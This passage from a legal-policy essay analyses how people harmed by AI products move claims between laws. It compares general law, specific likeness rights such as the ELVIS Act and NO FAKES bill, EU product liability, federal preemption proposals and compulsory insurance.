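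The analogy to Capone is weaker when both laws concern the same conduct. His unpaid taxes were separate from his murders, whereas Lehrman and Sage complained about the voice clones under every law they used. The publicity claim described their grievance better than copyright did, since they objected to the use of their voices rather than the copying of a few recordings. Richman and Stuntz also accept that prosecutors may have no realistic alternative in terrorism cases, and someone whose first claim has failed is often in the same position.

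### Laws stretched to fit

Judges who sympathise with a claimant may also stretch a law, and the stretched version will then apply to everyone. Scalia raised this concern about "mutant copyright law" in *Dastar*, and Oetken raised it about trademark rights in voices. The clearest example so far is the English ruling that gave Dale Vince data protection damages over a headline after his libel claim had failed.

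American judges have mostly resisted stretching laws to fit these claims. Judge Oetken dismissed the trademark claims over the voices. The judge in *Andersen v. Stability AI* dismissed the artists' unjust enrichment claim but let their claim over the look of their work continue, which may yet stretch trademark law. That risk is greater when no judge reviews the theory. No court tested the FTC's broad theory against Rytr, which the agency later dropped.

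### Unequal protection

Substitution also gives people different protection for the same injury depending on where they live. In the Clearview settlement that the Seventh Circuit overturned, an Illinois resident would have received ten times as much as someone in most other states, although the company had copied their faces in the same way. A single federal law could remove that difference, but not necessarily by raising everyone to the Illinois level.

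Money and legal knowledge also matter. A large publisher can routinely register its books, while a freelance illustrator may first hear of section 412 from a lawyer, when it is too late to claim statutory damages. Without those damages, the illustrator may not find a lawyer who will take even a strong claim for a share of the award.

### Paying twice

Companies object that moving between laws lets several enforcers punish them for one event. Dishman, in *Enforcement Piggybacking and Multistate Actions*, observes that American enforcers tend to target the same large, wealthy companies, so several may bring essentially the same case, but accepts that more than one action may be necessary to deter misconduct and compensate victims. OpenAI could reasonably object to repeated punishment, because ten states sued it in 2026 and several of the suits overlap.

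The objection is weaker when the payments have different purposes. Damages compensate a family for its own loss, while a penalty paid to Kentucky serves the state's interest in other children. Courts also have rules against compensating the same loss twice. In the Waits case, the jury awarded $100,000 under the Lanham Act on top of the sums for voice misappropriation, and the appeals court cancelled it as a duplicate. The court let Waits keep his legal fees, which the Lanham Act allowed, so pleading the second law still helped him.

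Huang's *Surprisingly Punitive Damages* describes a subtler problem, which can arise even in a single case. Legislators often set a minimum award above the typical loss because few people would otherwise bother to sue. If thousands or millions then sue together, the total can far exceed what anyone intended. Illinois had this problem with its biometric law. In 2023 the state's highest court held that the restaurant chain White Castle could be liable each time an employee scanned a finger, and the company estimated its exposure at more than $17 billion. The legislature responded in August 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same data in the same way.

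People in a large class usually get much less than the statutory amount. Facebook paid $650 million to settle an Illinois case over face recognition in photographs, and about 1.6 million claimants received a few hundred dollars each, though the statutory minimum was $1,000. That was still probably more than they would have got by suing alone. So far, double payment has been rarer in AI cases than no payment, as the enforcers who pursued Clearview and Lovo found.

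### A second enforcer as a backup

Zachary Clopton's *Redundant Public-Private Enforcement* (2016) compares overlapping enforcement, which lawyers tend to regard as waste, to the spare parts that engineers often add to a system on purpose. If legislators fear that enforcers are missing good cases, letting both agencies and private claimants sue can reduce errors, add resources and bring in more information. If they fear that the first enforcer will settle for too little, it helps if the settlement does not bind the second. Clopton's conditions are that the enforcers differ enough from one another and that courts deduct any damages a company has already paid.

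In several AI cases, the outcome of one legal action did not bind other enforcers. Megan Garcia's settlement did not bind Kentucky, the FTC's retreat over Rytr did not bind the states, and Kramer's acquittal in New Hampshire did not cancel his federal fine.

A backup legal route is useful if it is unlikely to fail for the same reason as the first attempt. Four European authorities fined Clearview and all four failed to collect, because they used the same law and had the same difficulty reaching a company in New York, so the fourth fine added little to the first. The Illinois case got further because a private organisation brought it under another law, in a court that Clearview could not ignore.

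Public and private enforcement can also weaken at the same time. *Public-Private Co-Enforcement Litigation* warns that recent restrictions on public agencies and on private suits put enforcement of American civil law at risk. Something similar could happen with AI if federal agencies bring fewer cases while companies' terms push users into arbitration.

The other argument for substitution is that it lets courts try out legal theories before legislators commit to them. Justice Louis Brandeis made the classic version of this point in 1932, when he described the American states as laboratories. The feature-by-feature rulings on social media design are a good example, because later claimants can see which defects to plead.

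However, testing a claim under a second-best law is useful only if a court rules on it, and settlements and bankruptcies have ended many of these cases early. Companies can choose which cases to settle, so the rulings may come disproportionately from cases they expected to win.

### How often do substitute claims succeed?

There seems to be no published count of AI lawsuits by both type of claim and outcome. The Authors Alliance's 2024 finding on preempted state claims is discouraging for claimants who rely on state law alongside copyright.

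The voice-cloning case had the opposite result. Oetken considered thirteen kinds of claim, counting the two consumer statutes together. He let one of the six federal claims and three of the seven state claims continue, and allowed the actors to rewrite another federal claim. The 36 counts in the first three American suits over Grok's images cannot yet be included in a tally of outcomes, because no judge had ruled on their merits.

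Payments give a different picture from rulings. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who stayed within copyright law and challenged a different act of copying. Consumer protection cases over AI products have brought in far less, such as the $2.5 million that the lender Earnest paid. But the authors could claim a large fixed sum for each of hundreds of thousands of registered books. Few people harmed by AI can multiply a claim this way, so the larger payment doesn't show that copyright is the better law in general.

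Counting lawsuits would also overstate how well substitution works, because the count would omit people who never sued. Someone who learns that the obvious law does not apply, and that suing under another law would cost $10,000 to win $500, usually gives up without leaving a court record.

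## How should AI liability be designed if claims can move between laws?

Legislators decide which laws a person harmed by AI can use and whether one law shuts out the others, though they cannot make every claim worth bringing. Recent laws and bills follow four designs. A country can combine them, but an exclusive regime leaves little room for the other three.

| Design | How it works | Who favours it | Example | Weak point |
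|---|---|---|---|---|
| General law | People use existing laws and move between them | India's government; the White House, for fraud, child and consumer protection | India's Consumer Protection Act 2019 | Old categories fit badly, and courts take years to adapt them |
| Specific right | A new statute creates a claim for one defined wrong | Record labels and performers | Tennessee's ELVIS Act | No help outside the definition |
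| Wider product liability | Software makers pay for harm from defects, and proof becomes easier | European Commission; some US senators | EU Product Liability Directive | Covers few kinds of loss |
| Exclusive regime | One law displaces the others | The Trump administration and parts of the AI industry | US preemption bills | People lose claims and may get nothing in return |

### General law, tested in India

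The simplest design is to leave existing laws unchanged and apply them to AI, as India's AI Governance Guidelines recommend. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well one of these laws, the Consumer Protection Act, would work for AI. The Act lets a consumer claim compensation from a manufacturer, seller or service provider for harm from a defective product or deficient service.

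They thought the Act's wording was broad enough to cover a chatbot that encourages self-harm, one that misstates a refund policy, and a coding agent that wipes a database. But the Act does not cover free services, which may exclude many chatbot users. In a product liability claim, distress counts only if it accompanies an injury, an illness or damage to property, and purely financial loss does not count. The owner of the wiped database may not qualify either, because the Act mostly leaves out people who buy for commercial purposes.

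It is also unclear who should pay. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic software calls a patient's cancer benign. The algorithm's developer, the maker of the device that contains it, the hospital and the supplier of the training images may all have contributed. All four could probably be liable under the Act, since a model developer or data supplier could count as a manufacturer, but the Act has no method for dividing the compensation among them. Kumar and colleagues suggest looking at the American rule that everyone in the chain of distribution is liable to the injured customer. The patient would then not have to work out whose mistake it was, but the hospital might have to pay for an error in a model it could not inspect.

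The study found no AI-related consumer cases in Indian courts, which it attributed to low public awareness and enforcers' lack of technical capacity. Indian courts do often hear claims over the use of a person's name, face or voice. This suggests that people use a well-known, narrow claim more than a broad one. But those claimants are often film stars, who would have good lawyers under any law.

### A right in one's own voice and face

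Tennessee was the first US state to write AI voice cloning into its publicity law. Its ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security Act) treats a simulation of someone's voice as their voice, settling a point that Lovo contested in New York. A federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), would create a national right over "digital replicas", highly realistic computer-generated versions of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. Denmark's government proposed adding a similar right to its copyright law in 2025.

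| | Tennessee's ELVIS Act | NO FAKES bill | Denmark's 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the right | Everyone, famous or not; heirs for at least 10 years | Everyone; heirs for 10 years, renewable up to 70 | Everyone, with extra protection for performers; heirs for 50 years |
| Who is liable | Anyone who knowingly uses or publishes a voice or likeness without permission; suppliers of tools made mainly for that | Anyone who knowingly publishes an unauthorised replica; suppliers of tools made or marketed for that; online services, usually after notice | Anyone who makes a realistic imitation available to the public without consent |
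| Remedies | Court order; proven loss and the infringer's profits | $5,000 per work from an individual, usually $25,000 from a company, or proven loss and profits if greater; legal fees; court order | Removal; compensation under ordinary Danish rules |
| Other laws | Remain available | Displaces some state claims and spares others | Remain available |

The fixed sums in the federal bill would help people who cannot prove much loss, such as a narrator whose name the public does not know. The bill would also remove several obstacles that Lehrman and Sage met. Claimants would have three years from discovering the replica, whereas New York allows one year from publication. Labelling the voice as AI-generated would not be a defence. The bill classes the new right as intellectual property for the purposes of Section 230, so the appeals courts' disagreement over state publicity rights would not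 affect claims under the bill. A licence would need a signature and a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, so a broad clause in a website's terms would probably not be enough.

The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act in June 2026. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, reported that some senators still had free speech concerns and that the House committee had not acted. The RIAA, the American record labels' trade association, praised the vote in *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026). Labels stand to benefit from the bill because a company with an exclusive contract could sue over a replica of its artist's voice. Britain may follow, since the law firm CMS reports that the British government is considering a right over digital likenesses.

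The bill exempts news, commentary, satire and parody, but its removal procedure favours the person who complains. A complainant signs a notice stating a good-faith belief that the replica is unauthorised. To get a parody restored, the person who posted it must sign a counter-notice before a notary, swear to it under penalty of perjury, and agree to be sued in federal court. The platform must then wait at least fourteen days before restoring the parody, and it may choose not to. A knowingly false notice can cost the sender $25,000 or more, but few amateur satirists will want to go to court to collect it.

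The gap for general tools is larger. Both the Tennessee statute and the federal bill cover tools made mainly for copying people without permission, but not general tools that can also do it. The federal bill expressly excludes general tools through a safe harbour for products that can produce replicas. The bill also covers only replicas that someone makes public.

### Product liability for software

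The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, although a substantially updated product can count as new. The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a phone or on the company's servers. A European court would therefore not have to decide whether an app such as Character.AI is a product, as Judge Conway had to in Florida. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity. It also excludes information itself, such as the contents of an e-book, so a company may still argue that a harmful answer from a chatbot is only information.

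The directive helps claimants most with proof. They still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but a court can help them as follows.

1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
3. The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
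4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. It cannot limit its liability to the injured person by contract, so its terms of service are not a defence. It also does not pay less because a third party contributed to the harm, which matters a great deal when a user misuses an AI tool.

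The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to private property and destruction of private data. Purely financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination are not grounds for a claim on their own. Megan Garcia's complaint about her son's death would therefore fit the directive well, while Derek Mobley's complaint about hiring software would not fit at all.

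The European Commission had planned a second law for cases like Mobley's. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have covered fault-based claims for any type of damage recognised by national law. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's proven fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement. Several governments and industry groups doubted that Europe needed another liability law so soon after the AI Act and the new product rules. Axel Voss, who handled the proposal in the European Parliament, accused the Commission of choosing legal uncertainty.

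Fault claims therefore remain under the national laws of 27 countries. If a bank's biased software refuses a small firm a loan and the firm loses money, in France it can rely on a general rule that whoever causes damage by fault must repair it. Germany's main tort provision protects listed interests such as health and property, and generally does not cover purely financial loss. In both countries the firm would have to show what went wrong inside a system it has never seen, without the help that the withdrawn directive would have given.

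In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD bill in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue developers over careless design or inadequate warnings. A company that deploys a system would also be liable if it substantially changed or deliberately misused the system. The bill defines harm more broadly than the EU does and includes emotional distress and damage to reputation. Injured people, the Justice Department and state attorneys general could all sue, and states could keep stronger laws. The First Amendment would be an obstacle, since Congress cannot remove a constitutional defence by calling a chatbot a product.

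### One exclusive regime

Some countries already have exclusive regimes for other harms. New Zealand has paid for accidental injuries from a public scheme since 1974, regardless of fault, and in return injured people generally cannot sue for compensation. Workers' compensation in the United States is a similar bargain between employees and employers. Under both systems, people give up the chance of a large award for a smaller but much more certain payment.

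The American proposals to displace state AI laws offer exclusivity but no compensation. The December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for legislation to displace conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI.

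In April 2026 the Justice Department moved to join xAI's suit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* noted that the department did not mention the task force, and that the Commerce Department had not published its list, due on 11 March. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that state legislators had still introduced more AI bills than the year before, including some from Republicans.

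The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes that Congress let states keep their general laws, including those against fraud and those protecting children and consumers, but bar them from regulating AI development or penalising developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". The restriction on penalties could matter more to victims than the one on regulating development. It could well override Minnesota's law on nudification tools. It is less clear whether it would block design defect claims, which rest on general law but often concern misuse by someone else. A court would have to decide whether an award of damages is a penalty.

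Congress has considered narrower versions.

- In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would displace some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* quotes the clause, which covers laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but not laws on activities once a model is in use.
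- In July, the two introduced a shorter bill on the largest developers, the FRONTIER Act. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes audits, incident reports and a uniform national standard on catastrophic risk.
- In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty on developers to design against catastrophic risks, a power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws. They had not published a text, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

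Supporters argue that fifty sets of rules burden AI companies, especially start-ups. This is a good argument about rules on development, because a company trains one model for the whole country and the strictest state could in effect set the rules for everyone. It is a weaker argument about damages, because carmakers also sell one product nationally and have long defended themselves under every state's injury laws.

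The states reply that Congress would be restricting them before it had done much itself. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that 104 Democratic, 98 Republican and one independent state legislator had asked Congress to remove preemption from the June draft. Consumer groups make a similar case for victims. In *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, Public Citizen objects that oversight would pass to a federal government that has repeatedly failed to enact protections. Past AI litigation partly supports these objections, since Garcia, St. Clair and the two voice actors relied mainly on state law. But those were mostly general laws, which the June draft would not have preempted.

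Some industry groups also opposed that draft, as did civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Narrowing the preemption won some of them over. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Other Democrats want no preemption at all, and the Office of Sen. Chris Murphy announced a bill to repeal the executive order. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any bill from the next Congress will have to survive a presidential veto. A broad federal liability law therefore looks unlikely for now.

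### A voice clone and a sexual deepfake under each design

Suppose a company clones the voice of a little-known narrator and sells it under an invented name. Separately, a stranger uses a general chatbot to turn a woman's holiday photograph into a realistic sexual image. How would the narrator and the woman each fare under the law?

| Design | Narrator against the cloning company | Woman against the chatbot company |
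|---|---|---|
| General law | Depends on the state; publicity, consumer and contract claims can go ahead in New York | Design defect, negligence and other claims, none yet tested in court |
| Specific right, as in the NO FAKES bill | Good claim over published samples; doubtful claim over the tool | Probably none as maker of the tool |
| Product liability, as in the EU | None | Possible if she suffers a recognised psychiatric injury |
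| Exclusive regime, as in the June 2026 draft | Keeps her state claims | Keeps her state claims |
| Exclusive regime with fixed payments | A set sum, if the scheme lists voice cloning | A set sum, if the scheme lists sexual images |

A specific right helps the narrator most, but the NO FAKES bill leaves a gap for her. The bill makes a tool unlawful only if it is mainly for making, or marketed as making, unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual". A company that sells her voice as "Kyle Snow" could argue that it has identified nobody. She could still sue over any sample it posts in her voice, and would get at least $25,000 per work if she won. Replacing "specifically identified" with a test of whether the company knew whose voice it was copying would close the gap. Product liability would not help her even if it covered lost income, because the clone works as advertised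 and so is not defective.

The NO FAKES bill would give the woman nothing if the stranger kept the picture to himself. If he posted it, she could claim at least $5,000 from him, assuming she could find him, and the bill would let her demand his identity from the platform. She could also notify the platform, which would have to remove the picture and later uploads that match it. A new picture made from the same photograph would not match, so she would have to complain again. A platform that had made no good-faith effort to meet its duties under the bill could owe up to $750,000.

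European product liability does not depend on publication. If she learned about the picture and became ill, she could argue that the chatbot was defective because people are entitled to expect it to refuse such requests. The stranger's involvement would not reduce the company's liability. If she was humiliated but not ill, she would have no claim under the directive and would have to rely on data protection or privacy law. The AI LEAD bill would suit her better because it counts emotional distress as harm.

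Neither claimant does well under every design, and what helps one often doesn't help the other. That is a good reason to add a specific right and wider product liability to general law, and to be wary of replacing general law with either.

### Savings clause or preemption

A legislature that adds a new claim has to decide what happens to existing claims. A savings clause, like Tennessee's, leaves them in place. Preempting them gives companies more certainty but leaves any harm the drafters forgot without a remedy.

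The NO FAKES bill combines the two approaches, and its wording could cause disputes. It displaces state claims over digital replicas "in an expressive work", except for claims "regarding a digital replica" under state law as it existed on 2 January 2025. The ELVIS Act clearly survives. New York's much older publicity statute may not, because it does not mention replicas of living people and Judge Oetken applied it to voice clones only in July 2025. A company could argue that the statute provided no digital replica claim on 2 January. It might also dispute whether a podcast narration is an expressive work. The drafters could avoid both disputes by naming the state statutes they want to keep.

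The bill also leaves later state laws on sexual replicas in force, but only if the images show "sexually explicit conduct" as federal criminal law defines it. Minnesota's definition is broader, so xAI might argue that the federal bill displaced part of the state's law.

The EU directive takes a middle course. Member states cannot make product liability for defects stricter or more lenient than the directive, but claims on other grounds, such as contract or fault, remain. This is probably the better model for a general statute, since companies get uniform rules for defect claims and injured people can still sue on other grounds.

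### Who may sue, and how often the company pays

The NO FAKES bill leaves enforcement to individuals, their heirs and licensees, and record companies. That works for a singer with a label behind her, but a teenager whose classmates are sharing a fake picture of her needs a parent willing to go to federal court. Minnesota and the AI LEAD bill give a public enforcer the same power to act, which also covers people who never find out who harmed them.

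Having more enforcers increases the risk of double payment, but legislators can manage it. Suppose a company saves a $40,000 fee by cloning a singer and makes $100,000 in profit, $40,000 of which comes from the unpaid fee. Under the NO FAKES bill, she would receive $100,000, made up of her $40,000 loss and the $60,000 of profit that those damages don't already cover. If she also won under Tennessee law, which uses much the same formula, a careless court could award her $200,000 for one wrong, and the bill has no rule for that situation.

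One more sentence in the statute would prevent double recovery by requiring courts to deduct whatever the claimant has already received for the same loss. The deduction should not apply to penalties owed to a state. Legislators should also decide whether fixed damages are owed per person, per work or per copy, because a similar question made the Illinois biometric cases so expensive.

### Companies abroad

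Lawmakers usually deal with foreign companies by making someone local answer for them. Under the EU directive, an injured person can claim against the importer or the company's authorised representative in the Union, and sometimes against the warehouse business that handled the product. This works well for physical products such as toasters, but an AI service that people use through a website may have no importer or warehouse. A company that ignores EU law may also fail to appoint a representative, as Clearview did. The AI LEAD bill would require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States who can receive lawsuits.

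The NO FAKES bill is less consistent. Its liability clause covers conduct affecting "interstate or foreign commerce", but its clause on who can sue mentions only interstate commerce. A foreign voice-cloning company would use this difference in its defense. Adding "or foreign" to the second clause would remove that argument.

Private claims have an advantage over fines because many American states will enforce a foreign court's award of compensation if the company had a fair hearing and the court had proper authority over it. French residents with a damages judgment against Clearview might therefore get further in New York than the French regulator has with its fine. They would still have to persuade an American judge that a French court had power over a company with no French customers, and Vermont lost on that kind of problem.

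### Companies that cannot pay

None of this helps if the company cannot pay. The economist Steven Shavell showed that a company will ignore any liability beyond its assets. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2026) applies this point to AI legal advice, which start-ups can sell to thousands of people with very little capital. It proposes liability insurance, with premiums that adjust to the service's record and fixed payments for users who get bad advice.

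Compulsory insurance could improve safety as well as compensation. Suppose a company has $1 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of an error that does $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the company can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is $10,000. A safety measure that costs $100,000 and halves the risk would prevent $250,000 of expected harm but save the company only $5,000, so the company would not buy it. If the law made the company insure the full $50 million, a premium equal to the expected harm would be $500,000, and the measure would cut that to $250,000. The company would then have a good reason to buy the measure, provided that the insurer checks that it is in place.

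That condition is hard to meet because insurers set prices from past losses, and AI has a short record. Insurers also prefer independent risks, but one flaw in a popular model can harm customers of many companies at once. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. Insurance also rarely covers deliberate wrongdoing, so a policy might not have covered a company that lied to the people whose voices it cloned.

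The proposal by Amir and colleagues, too, protects customers, but the narrator and the woman in the photograph are not customers. They would need something closer to compulsory car insurance, under which an injured pedestrian can claim from the driver's insurer. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance for high-risk AI, but the Commission left it out of the 2022 proposal and promised to revisit it. The new product liability directive lets member states use compensation funds where the liable company is insolvent, preferably without public money. A levy on AI companies could pay for such a fund, but careful companies would subsidize careless ones unless the levy, like an insurance premium, depended on each company's record.
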